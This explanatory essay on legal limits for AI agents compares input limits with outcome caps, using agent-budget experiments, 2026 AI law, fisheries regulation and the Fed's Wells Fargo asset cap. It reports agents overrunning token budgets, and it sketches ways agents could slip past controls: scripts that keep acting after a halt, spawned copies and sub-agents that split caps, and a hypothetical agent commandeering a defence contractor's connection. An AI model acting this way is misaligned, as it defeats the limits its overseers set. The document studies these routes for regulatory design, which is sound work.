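# Legal limits on AI agents: restricting inputs in advance or capping outcomes afterwards

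## What the two kinds of limit restrict, and when each applies

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human review of each step. Its tools may include a web browser, an email account, a company's ordering system or a program that runs code. A law can limit an agent in two ways. An input limit restricts the money, running time, computing power, tools or permissions the agent may use. An outcome cap restricts what the agent holds or has changed at a given moment, such as the total value of the unpaid orders it has placed. Software owns and owes nothing in law, so "what the agent holds" means what its deployer holds or owes because of it. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and is legally responsible for it.

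### What an agent does

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text when a user asks for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Given an open-ended goal such as market research, an agent plans the work and carries it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other outside tools. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, appeared in January 2025 and ordered groceries or booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser, much as a person would. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details to do such work, and that some agents then run for hours with nobody watching. A law can withhold or ration inputs such as credentials, accounts and payment details.

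*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and identified what employees liked, but the business had lost money by the end of the month. Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

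The losses were trivial, but they arose in different ways. A ceiling on purchases could have stopped the agent from buying fish, but not from giving away a console the shop already owned, because that required no spending. A cap on the shop's total losses would have covered both.

### Two separate questions

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out seven factors that shape the design of AI legislation. The first is whether to prevent a harm or respond to it. Lawyers call a limit ex ante if it operates before the action takes effect, and ex post if it operates afterwards. Whether the limit restricts inputs or outcomes is a separate question, so there are four possible combinations.

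| | Before the action takes effect (ex ante) | After the action has taken effect (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | A permission: the agent has no password for the contract-signing tool | An audit of usage: an inspector reads last month's logs and finds that the agent ran longer than the law allows |
| **Outcomes** | A pre-commit check: the ordering system refuses an order that would push the total past the cap | A penalty for excessive holdings: a regulator finds that the total has passed the cap and fines the deployer |

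Restricting inputs in advance is the top-left cell, and capping outcomes afterwards is the bottom-right one. It is natural to contrast them because many real limits fall into those two cells. A deployer hands over inputs piece by piece (an account, a password, a budget) and can withhold any of them. An outcome is a total over many actions, and someone has to add it up, often from records that arrive later.

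The two kinds of limit differ in both what they restrict and when they apply, so it is easy to credit a result to the wrong cause. Suppose a regulator fines a company for excessive holdings, but the fine comes too late to prevent a loss. The problem is timing, and an audit of an input, such as the agent's running time, would have come just as late. Now suppose the company and the regulator cannot agree on how to value the holdings. This problem comes from capping an outcome, and it would remain even if the cap were checked before each order.

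An outcome cap can also operate ex ante. If every order passes through one system that keeps a running total, the system can test each order against the cap before sending it. An input limit, however, may exist only in a regulation, with no technical barrier to enforce it. The agent can then exceed the limit until somebody reads the logs.

### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent normally commits $5,000 an hour over an eight-hour day, or $40,000 a day, because that is what the factory ordinarily needs. It could commit $50,000 an hour if nothing restricted it.

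Suppose the law can limit this agent in two ways. The input limit allows $40,000 of orders a day and denies the agent access to the contract-signing tool, which it could use to bind the company to supply agreements lasting months or years. The outcome cap allows $100,000 of open commitments, meaning orders the company has placed but neither paid for nor cancelled. A supervisor can stop the agent but receives its records six hours late, so at 3 p.m. the supervisor sees the position as it stood at 9 a.m.

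At its normal pace, the agent uses up the daily allowance just as the working day ends, but at full speed it would do so in 48 minutes. If the company has no open commitments at the start and pays for nothing in the meantime, the agent reaches the $100,000 cap after two and a half normal working days, or after two hours at full speed without a daily ceiling.

Both limits come in dollars, and it is tempting to treat the daily ceiling as a smaller version of the cap. It is an input limit all the same, because it measures how much spending authority the agent has used, whatever became of the orders. Economists would call the daily figure a flow and the open commitments a stock. The difference shows as soon as the two figures part company:

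- The agent orders $40,000 of parts on each of three days and the company pays for none of them. The agent has kept to its daily ceiling throughout, yet open commitments stand at $120,000, above the cap.
- The agent starts a day with no open commitments and orders $60,000 of parts. It has broken the daily ceiling and is still $40,000 below the cap.
- The agent orders $40,000 of parts by noon and the company cancels them all. Open commitments return to their earlier level, but the agent has used its allowance and may order nothing more that day.

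Instructions to agents can also make the two kinds of limit hard to tell apart. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The $100,000 is an input limit, while the $1 million is a target, not a cap. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must seek the user's consent and whether it may delegate work to other agents. These questions are about permissions, so they also concern inputs. The user has set no cap on how much unsold stock or unpaid debt the agent may build up.

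### What AI law requires in December 2026

AI law in force in December 2026 mostly requires companies to manage risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and much of it applies to the developers of powerful models. The main European statute, the European Union's AI Act, has no separate category for agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, but its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation, requires transparency from systems that deal with people or generate content, and obliges providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to manage that risk, including the risk from use in agents. In the United States, a California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents,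 according to Tam's *United States* (2026). A New York statute takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and Congress has not passed the pending bills that would impose mandatory ones. In May 2026, China issued non-statutory guidelines on agents that stress safety and controllability, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported.

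The most demanding European duties, which concern "high-risk" systems, do not yet apply. These systems are either products or safety components under EU product law, or systems for use in one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems under product law. According to its preamble, it did so because the technical standards and the national bodies that were to assess compliance were not ready.

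Some agents may stay outside the high-risk class even then. Classification depends partly on the provider's intended use, which is hard to determine for a tool that can do many things. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. An agent built only to buy parts for a factory does not obviously belong in any of the listed areas. Even if it were classed as high-risk, the duties on performance would not set a numerical requirement for it. Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Lawyers would call this a standard, because its content is settled case by case, rather than a rule, whose content is fixed in advance.

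The duties that the Commission and Tam describe set no numerical limit on the money, time or tools an agent may use, or on the total it may hold. Tam mentions restricting an AI system's permissions only as a step that companies should consider. Older or more specialised law could still contain a binding numerical limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity, product liability and sector-specific legislation that applies alongside the AI Act, and a numerical limit in any of these laws would bind a firm that acts through an agent. Under AI statutes, though, both limits on the fictional purchasing agent are still hypothetical.

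Payment rules come closest to setting numerical limits, but the legislature leaves the amounts to others. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, whose Article 26 covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria, such as a maximum price, or none. The seller of the agent would thus have to offer an input limit, and the consumer would set the amount. The Act, which is not yet law, would not cover an agent that a manufacturer uses for its own purchasing.

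India has a specific figure, but it comes from a payment scheme. Customers of UPI, the country's instant-payment network, can set money aside for a series of later debits, and banks cap the amount at ₹10,000 (about $105) for up to 90 days. Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI* cites sources who said that the network's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, planned to base payments by AI agents partly on this mechanism, and that the amount and period might change. The cap is an input limit that applies in advance, because the agent could not draw on any money beyond what the customer had set aside. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported on 11 September that the operator had paused the plan.

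In the United States, the card network Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to enforce controls matching what the user has delegated, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Federal law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts is less protective. Once a consumer hands over credentials, it presumes they authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $200 but gives it credentials that work for $2,000, the input limit therefore does not bind the bank. It is unsettled whether the user can recover anything spent above $200 from the company that provided the agent.

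Two American proposals from 2026 fall into opposite cells of the table. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act would give consumers a right to use their own agents on large platforms. Its definition of such an agent, quoted in Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, requires the agent's authority to be "scope-limited, and revocable", which restricts permissions before the agent acts. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into other systems. It applies after an agent has acted and, in Dickinson Wright's account, contains no spending ceiling or tool restriction.

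## Limits on an agent's budget, running time and tools

AI statutes do not explain how an input limit on an agent would work, but companies that pay for agents' computing have a reason to work this out. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a team that was billed $47,000 after two of its agents got stuck in a loop, and proposes a formal system of limits. The paper uses "contract" to mean a specification that software enforces, not an agreement between legal parties.

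### How a budget stops an agent

A contract lists the tools an agent may use, how long it may run and how much of each resource it may consume. The resources include calls to outside software, rounds of revision, money, and tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. One set of example figures allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds and $5. Each resource *i* has a budget *b*ᵢ and a running total *c*ᵢ(*t*), the amount the agent has used by time *t*. The agent complies as long as *c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every resource. Enforcement takes four steps:

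1. The deployer sets the budgets and the list of tools before the agent starts.
2. After each action, a monitoring program outside the agent adds what the action used to the running totals.
3. If any total has reached its budget, or the time has run out, the monitor halts the agent. An agent that has used all its tokens must stop even if it has 40 calls left.
4. The system records how the contract ended and releases whatever the agent did not use.

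Agents can also start other agents and give them work. Without a further rule, an agent with 100,000 tokens could start ten sub-agents and give each 100,000. Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. They suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and returning unspent amounts to a shared pool.

The monitor can intervene only between actions, because model providers report the tokens a call has used after the call ends. A call that begins when the total is just under the budget can push it well over. If the largest possible call uses *m* tokens, an agent with a budget of *b* tokens will use fewer than *b* + *m*. If *n* agents share the budget, each may have a call in progress when the total reaches *b*, and the bound rises to *b* + *nm*. The deployer can reduce *m* by limiting the length of each answer.

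### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | One agent wrote code and another tested it, on 70 problems. Each problem ran once under a contract (50,000 tokens, 3 rounds) and once without a token limit (6 rounds) | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which may be chance (p = 0.13) |
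| Research reports | Three agents in sequence researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, with and without budgets | The sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, and quality varied less |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three contracts, with 30, 60 or 90 seconds and increasing amounts of reasoning | The agents solved 70%, 76% and 86% |
| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios, with and without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | Agents under contract used 23% fewer tokens at similar quality. One agent without a contract got stuck in a loop and delivered nothing |

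In the code-review experiment, contracts made agents' token use much more predictable. Its standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens, when some runs used far more than the average, to about 3,200. But the contract changed the token budget, the limit on rounds and the prompt at once. The average run under contract used only 7% of its 50,000-token budget, so the budget can rarely have stopped a run. The tighter limit on rounds and the prompts, which told agents how much they had left, probably account for most of the reduction in token use.

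There were no violations in the research experiment, which is unsurprising because the software checked the budgets when it handed them out. One run is more informative because an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

Ye and Tan also compared eight frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock. All eight let developers limit the number of rounds, set a timeout and observe what the agent does. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partly supported them. Four fully supported limits on the rate of requests, and the other four partly supported them. None offered a budget in money, a deadline for the whole task or a rule that sub-agents' budgets must fit within the parent's. Developers would therefore need to add little to comply with a law requiring timeouts, but most would have to build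 something new if the law required a single budget for an agent and everything it delegates.

### Why telling a model its budget is not enough

The simplest way to limit an agent is to state the budget in its instructions. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight.

More recent models have the same weakness. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on ten models a budget of 5 million tokens and ten hours to label millions of items. The agents could check what remained at any time, and their instructions warned that the software would end the run when either the tokens or the time ran out. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one of them, a summary of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned monitoring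 the budget, but the agent, built on this OpenAI model, then launched a script that sent thousands of samples to the model one after another and soon ran out of tokens.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that access controls prevent an agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt telling it not to. A legal input limit would need the same kind of barrier outside the model.

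Such a barrier is blunt. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) points out that operating systems can end a program but cannot weigh the value of letting it finish. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, some agents did much better. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the average score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Other agents barely improved, so the budget explained only part of their poor results.

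### What an input limit guarantees

A well-enforced input limit ensures that an agent will not use much more of a resource than the limit allows. This is a real protection when the resource is money, because an agent that can draw on only $40,000 cannot spend more. Limiting running time or the number of steps only makes harm less likely.

Suppose each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful act, independent of the other steps. The chance that one step is harmless is 1 − *h*, and the chance that all *T* steps are harmless is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

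1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

If *h* is 0.1%, this comes to 63% over 1,000 steps, 9.5% over 100 steps and 1% over 10 steps. Real steps are not independent, however. An agent that has misread its instructions may act harmfully from the start. In that case, a shorter run reduces the number of harmful acts but hardly changes the chance of at least one.

The formula doesn't account for the size of the harm. An agent could sign a five-year supply agreement or delete the only copy of a database in a single step. To limit the size of the harm, the law has to restrict what the agent can do in each step. If no step can cause a loss greater than *d*, then *T* steps can cause a loss of at most *Td*. Denying the purchasing agent the contract-signing tool helps limit the harm by removing the largest single commitments the agent could make.

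Even with a daily ceiling of $40,000, the purchasing agent's open commitments can exceed the $100,000 cap on the third day if the company settles nothing. How high they rise depends on how long orders stay open. If suppliers allow four weeks, or 20 working days, for payment and the company uses all of that time, commitments level off at 20 × $40,000, or $800,000. To keep them to $100,000 with a daily ceiling alone, the law would have to set it at $5,000, an eighth of what the factory ordinarily needs. A daily ceiling can replace the cap only if the regulator knows how quickly the company pays and the company keeps paying at that speed.

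An agent can stay within its budget and still do the wrong thing. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

### Budgets that buy more as models improve

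A legal limit on computing power or running time stays the same until someone amends it, while the work an agent can do within it grows. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this growth on eight open-ended problems in AI research, comparing 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 with the best attempt by human experts on each problem. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

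The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For leading models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If the faster pace lasted a year, a result that once took the full 40 hours would take two and a half.

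The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. If a regulator wants to keep a particular dangerous result out of reach, the faster figure is the relevant one, because the computing time needed for that result is shrinking quickly. The slower figure fits better if the aim is to limit how far an agent can get with its whole budget. Both figures come from research problems that give quick feedback, and progress may differ in other work.

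*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates based on other methods, which also show rapid growth in efficiency. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a set level of performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a study of prices by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

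A ceiling on purchases is less exposed to this problem, because even a more capable model can't order more than a $40,000 ceiling allows, but a limit on running time is fully exposed. If the law restricted the purchasing agent only to an eight-hour day, the agent could commit $40,000 in that time at its normal pace and $400,000 at full speed.

### What happened when regulators limited fishing

Fisheries regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Many try to limit the catch by restricting fishing effort, such as the number of boats or days at sea. But boats acquire better sonar, navigation and nets, so a day at sea yields more fish. Specialists call this effort creep.

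ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* describes an analysis of more than 50 studies in which University of British Columbia researchers found that boats' capacity to catch fish grows by about 2% a year. At that rate, ten boats have the fishing power of twenty after 35 years. *Technological development in fisheries management* gives a higher average of 3.2% a year, an increase that managers often ignore. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 3.5% overall, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

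These rates are much lower than those for AI. At 3.2% a year, a limit on fishing days becomes 17% too high in five years, while a limit on computing power becomes too high by the same amount in less than two months if AI efficiency triples every year.

But effort creep is not inevitable. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, sell tuna fleets a limited number of fishing days each year. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) found no clear sign in data from 2007 to 2024 that the fleets were fitting more fishing into each day. In the group's waters, boats cast their nets slightly less than once a day on average throughout the period, and the catch per cast showed no long-term trend.

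For one method, fishing around floating objects, the catch per cast had risen from 1990 to about 2007, as fleets adopted drifting rafts that attract fish and carry satellite buoys. Most of that rise came before the limits on days. Hamer and Teears suggest that access fees may have helped to end it by discouraging boats from following rafts across national boundaries. They also warn that better technology could be hiding the effect of declining stocks. The fishery is some evidence that a fixed limit can hold once the main technical change is over, but AI agents have not yet reached that point.

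In the same fishery, boats' logbooks have increasingly understated fishing days since about 2010, apparently because crews record time spent searching for fish as transit, which does not count as fishing. Hamer and Teears now use satellite tracking instead. If a law limited an agent's running hours, a deployer could similarly record some of those hours as "testing" or "standby", unless someone else kept the record.

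### Switching to inputs that nobody limits

A regulated firm can also replace a restricted input with an unrestricted one. In *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery*, Dupont (1991) found that two types of salmon vessel in British Columbia could do this, and questioned the usefulness of input controls. Boyce (2004) refers to "considerable evidence" of such substitution in fisheries.

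Squires (2016), in *Firm behavior under quantity controls*, found the opposite in a Malaysian fishery, where firms could not replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones because they used the two together. Restricting one input would therefore reduce the use of others. An input limit works best under these conditions, and a regulator has to find out whether they hold.

They probably do not hold for most AI agents, which can often reach the same result in several ways. Jaffe and Sherburn's test, for example, limited time on the chip but not the number of tokens, so a model could reason at length before using any chip time. An agent without the contract-signing tool might accept a supplier's terms by email, and a court might hold the company to them. A deployer whose agent has reached its limit could also start a second one. Ye and Tan's rule on sub-agents would not prevent this, because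 the new agent has no parent whose budget it must share. A law would have to apply the limit to all the deployer's agents together.

### Programs and permissions that outlast the agent

An agent with too few tokens for a task can build a cheaper substitute for the model, and that substitute can keep working after the agent has stopped. Sonthalia and colleagues gave their agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items and far too few tokens to run the model on each one. The agents had to build substitutes, such as a set of rules or a small model. On one task, judging whether products matched shoppers' searches, Opus 5 did this for about $26. Running the model on every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. The substitute scored about 82% as high as the model.

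In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent's result fell below the range expected of the same model working item by item. But the programs the agents built almost never called the model again once they were finished. A token budget therefore limits what an agent can do to build such a program, but hardly affects how much work the program then does.

The experiment ended with each run, so it does not show that agents leave programs running. But a token budget would not prevent them from doing so. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a script that reorders parts every night using the company's password. If the monitor halts the agent on Tuesday, the script still places another order on Wednesday. To stop the script, the limit has to apply to the ordering account, whatever software is using it.

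Similarly, when a company gives an agent access to a database for one project, the agent keeps that access after the project ends unless someone withdraws it. According to IMDA, current systems typically grant fixed permissions in advance, while agents need permissions that change with the task. IMDA recommends permissions that expire after a set time or session and that agents cannot pass on. It also recommends a central register of agents, so that a company can find and remove identities it no longer needs.

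According to Mondaq, a user in the United States is generally responsible for an agent's payments until the bank learns that the user has revoked the agent's credentials. The main exception is when the bank has breached its own security procedures.

IMDA describes a company, Terminal 3, whose payroll agent has permission to act for only one monthly cycle at a time. Before each cycle, the director of human resources specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any that fall outside them. Unlike an ordinary password, which works until somebody cancels it, the permission must be renewed every month.

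### Rules and proposals that limit inputs

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance on input limits for agents. It first appeared on 22 January 2026 as a guide to best practice, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, and IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA advises companies to limit an agent's tools, its freedom to choose its own steps and what it can affect, for instance by running it in a closed environment. It also recommends limiting how often an agent may use a tool, and never letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

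The guidance leaves each company to set its own limits. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, classified the requests its IT agent receives by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

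Card networks' rules have more force because a network can fine companies that break them. Besides the spending controls already described, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records of transactions, according to Mondaq, and Mastercard has issued rules or guidance. A company that follows the rules can still face a claim from a customer whose agent exceeded its authority.

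Wagman writes that, in practice, users mostly limit price, timing and the type of product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, also requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time is little more than a faster checkout button. The limits users set in advance would then matter more.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting the agency of the system itself. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it can proceed without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators would test agents before release and set lower limits for sensitive industries. They would also ban anyone from developing or deploying a system above an absolute ceiling.

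Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency by training simple statistical models, called probes, to recognise each of the three properties in a language model's internal activity. Other probes would increase or decrease that activity. They argue that this measure would be harder for an agent to manipulate than one based on its outputs. They have not yet shown that the method works, and acknowledge that it needs testing across different kinds of agent.

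Even with a reliable measure of agency, regulators would have to revise the ceiling as models improved, as they would with a computing budget. Boddy and Joseph define agency separately from intelligence, so a more capable model could do more at the same permitted level of agency.

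## Caps on what an agent holds or changes

An outcome cap stays just as strict as models improve. If the cap is $100,000 of open commitments, an agent that orders ten times as fast reaches it sooner but must still stop there.

A cap also lets the deployer choose how to comply, which is its main attraction. The purchasing agent's open commitments depend on how much it orders and how quickly the company pays, and the company can adjust either. It can order $40,000 of parts a day and pay within two and a half days, or order $20,000 a day and pay within five. The legislature does not have to know which arrangement is cheapest, and the company can switch when its suppliers change their terms.

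This freedom is especially useful with agents. Kolt argues that monitoring might not work on them, because they act at unprecedented speed and scale and people cannot interpret their decisions. A regulator who checks a cap can look at the total without interpreting the agent's reasoning. But the cap does not cover how the agent reached that total. An agent that lies to a supplier to get a discount ends up with smaller commitments, which help it stay under the cap, so other laws have to deal with the lie.

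### What to count and how to value it

To turn "the agent may not hold too much" into a number, a legislature first has to choose a quantity.

| Quantity | Possible measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Balance of the accounts the agent can draw on | Debts and promises |
| Commitments | Value of unpaid orders and signed contracts | Cash the agent has already spent |
| Accounts | Number open with banks, shops and online services | What the agent can do with each one |
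| Credentials | Number of passwords, keys and permissions | The difference between a newsletter login and an administrator's password |
| Computing power | Servers the agent has rented or otherwise controls | Programs it has left on other people's machines |
| Records altered | Number of database entries changed | How much each entry matters |

What to cap depends on the harm. If the worry is that a company will owe more than it can pay, commitments are the natural choice. Computing power and credentials matter more if the worry is that an agent will become hard to stop. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an agent needs money, energy and especially computing power whatever its goal. If they are right, capping these would restrain an agent even when nobody knows its goal.

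The law also needs a rule for valuing commitments. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a five-year supply agreement at $3,000 a month, which the company can end with three months' notice. The agreement is worth $180,000 at face value, well above the cap, but the company could get out of it for $9,000. Values can also change while the agent does nothing. If it has placed orders in euros worth $95,000 and the dollar weakens by 10%, the same orders are worth about $104,500, and the law has to settle whether that is a breach.

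Netting means subtracting holdings that offset each other. If the agent has ordered $130,000 of steel and the company has already agreed to sell $70,000 of it, the net exposure is $60,000. That figure is reasonable as long as the buyer pays, but if the buyer goes bankrupt, the company still owes the full $130,000. Netting makes even less sense for caps on what an agent changes, because an agent that corrupts 1,000 records and repairs 1,000 others has altered 2,000 records, while the net figure would be zero.

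Finally, lawmakers have to choose whether a cap applies at every moment or to an average over some period. A cap that applies at every moment prohibits all brief peaks above the limit, including harmless ones such as stocking up before a holiday. A cap on the average allows those peaks, but it can also allow a dangerous one.

### The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the total assets of the bank Wells Fargo. Customers had complained of receiving products they never requested, among other abuses. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explained that the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, and that it could not grow further until it improved its governance and controls.

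The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) based its cap on a form that bank holding companies already file. Without written approval, the bank could not "take any action that would cause" its average total assets over the current and previous quarters to exceed the $1.952 trillion it had reported for the end of 2017. Using a figure from existing accounts left little room to argue about what counted as an asset. Because the order refers to actions the bank takes, a rise in asset values caused only by exchange rates may not breach the cap.

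The average allowed for temporary fluctuations, according to *Exhibit 13* (2023), part of Wells Fargo's annual report. That allowance is small for a bank whose assets change by a few per cent in a quarter, but it would be far too large for an agent. Over 182 days, an agent with a $100,000 cap on its average holdings could hold $1 million for 18 days and nothing for the rest without exceeding the cap.

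The bank complied partly by reducing deposits, because each deposit adds to a bank's assets. Wells Fargo's *1Q18 Quarterly Supplement* (2018) reported that assets had fallen by $36.4 billion in three months. Most of this came from a $32 billion fall in deposits from financial institutions. Steps the bank took to comply caused about $15 billion of that fall in deposits. The bank expected the cap to cost it $300–400 million in after-tax profit that year.

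Low-risk assets were among the first that Wells Fargo cut. Risk.net's *Wells Fargo sheds low risk assets* describes a further cut of $35.7 billion in the second quarter, which reduced assets with low "risk weights", the factors regulators use to reflect how likely an asset is to lose value. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of total assets during 2018. Their dollar value fell slightly, so the bank held a riskier mix without taking more measured risk overall. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* reports that by the end of 2019 the bank had also cut its cash and expanded its short-term lending against securities.

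A cap that counts every dollar of assets equally encourages a firm to give up the assets that earn least, which are often the safest. An agent limited to a fixed number of credentials would have a similar reason to drop a newsletter login and keep an administrator's password.

The bank's freedom to choose also had a drawback for the public. When the pandemic began, Wells Fargo said the cap was preventing it from lending more to struggling small businesses (Axios, *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions*, 2020). The Federal Reserve (2020) replied that the cap limited only the bank's overall size, not any type of activity. It nevertheless stopped counting loans made under two emergency programmes towards the cap, and required the bank to give the benefits from those loans to the Treasury or to approved non-profit organisations.

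The cap lasted more than seven years. In June 2025, the Federal Reserve announced that Wells Fargo had met the conditions for lifting it (*Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). The bank had improved its governance and risk management, and both outside reviewers and the Federal Reserve had assessed the improvements. The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

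The cap appears to have limited the bank's growth. Its assets were $1.948 trillion at the end of 2021 and $1.932 trillion at the end of 2023, and first passed $2 trillion in the quarter after the cap ended, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. Siddharth Vij, a finance researcher quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, estimated that the cap cost the bank 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits.

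The Federal Reserve used the cap as leverage, since Wells Fargo could end it by fixing its controls. A legislature could similarly raise the cap for deployers that show they can control their agents. But checks would have to be more frequent than the quarterly accounts that were enough for Wells Fargo, because an agent can exceed its cap in an afternoon.

### Copies, sub-agents and other people's accounts

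Wells Fargo could not have avoided the cap by moving loans to a subsidiary, because the cap applied to the group's consolidated assets. A separate cap for each agent would be as easy to avoid as a separate budget for each. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If the main agent and its 100 sub-agents each had $99,000 of open commitments, each would comply with a $100,000 cap, but their commitments would total almost $10 million.

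Dividing the cap equally does not work well either. Each agent would get about $990, which is too little for busy agents, while idle agents would leave their shares unused. The shares would also change whenever a sub-agent started or finished. It is simpler to keep one total for all the agents that work for the deployer.

This requires linking each action to a deployer, which may be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to look for better routes. Three months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the route.

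An agent could also hold assets through a nominee, a person or firm that lends its name to an account somebody else controls. In US securities law, the rule in eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* covers people who have an indirect interest in a security through a contract or other arrangement. A cap on agents would need a similar rule to stop a deployer from putting its agents' orders in an employee's name.

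### How position limits add up accounts

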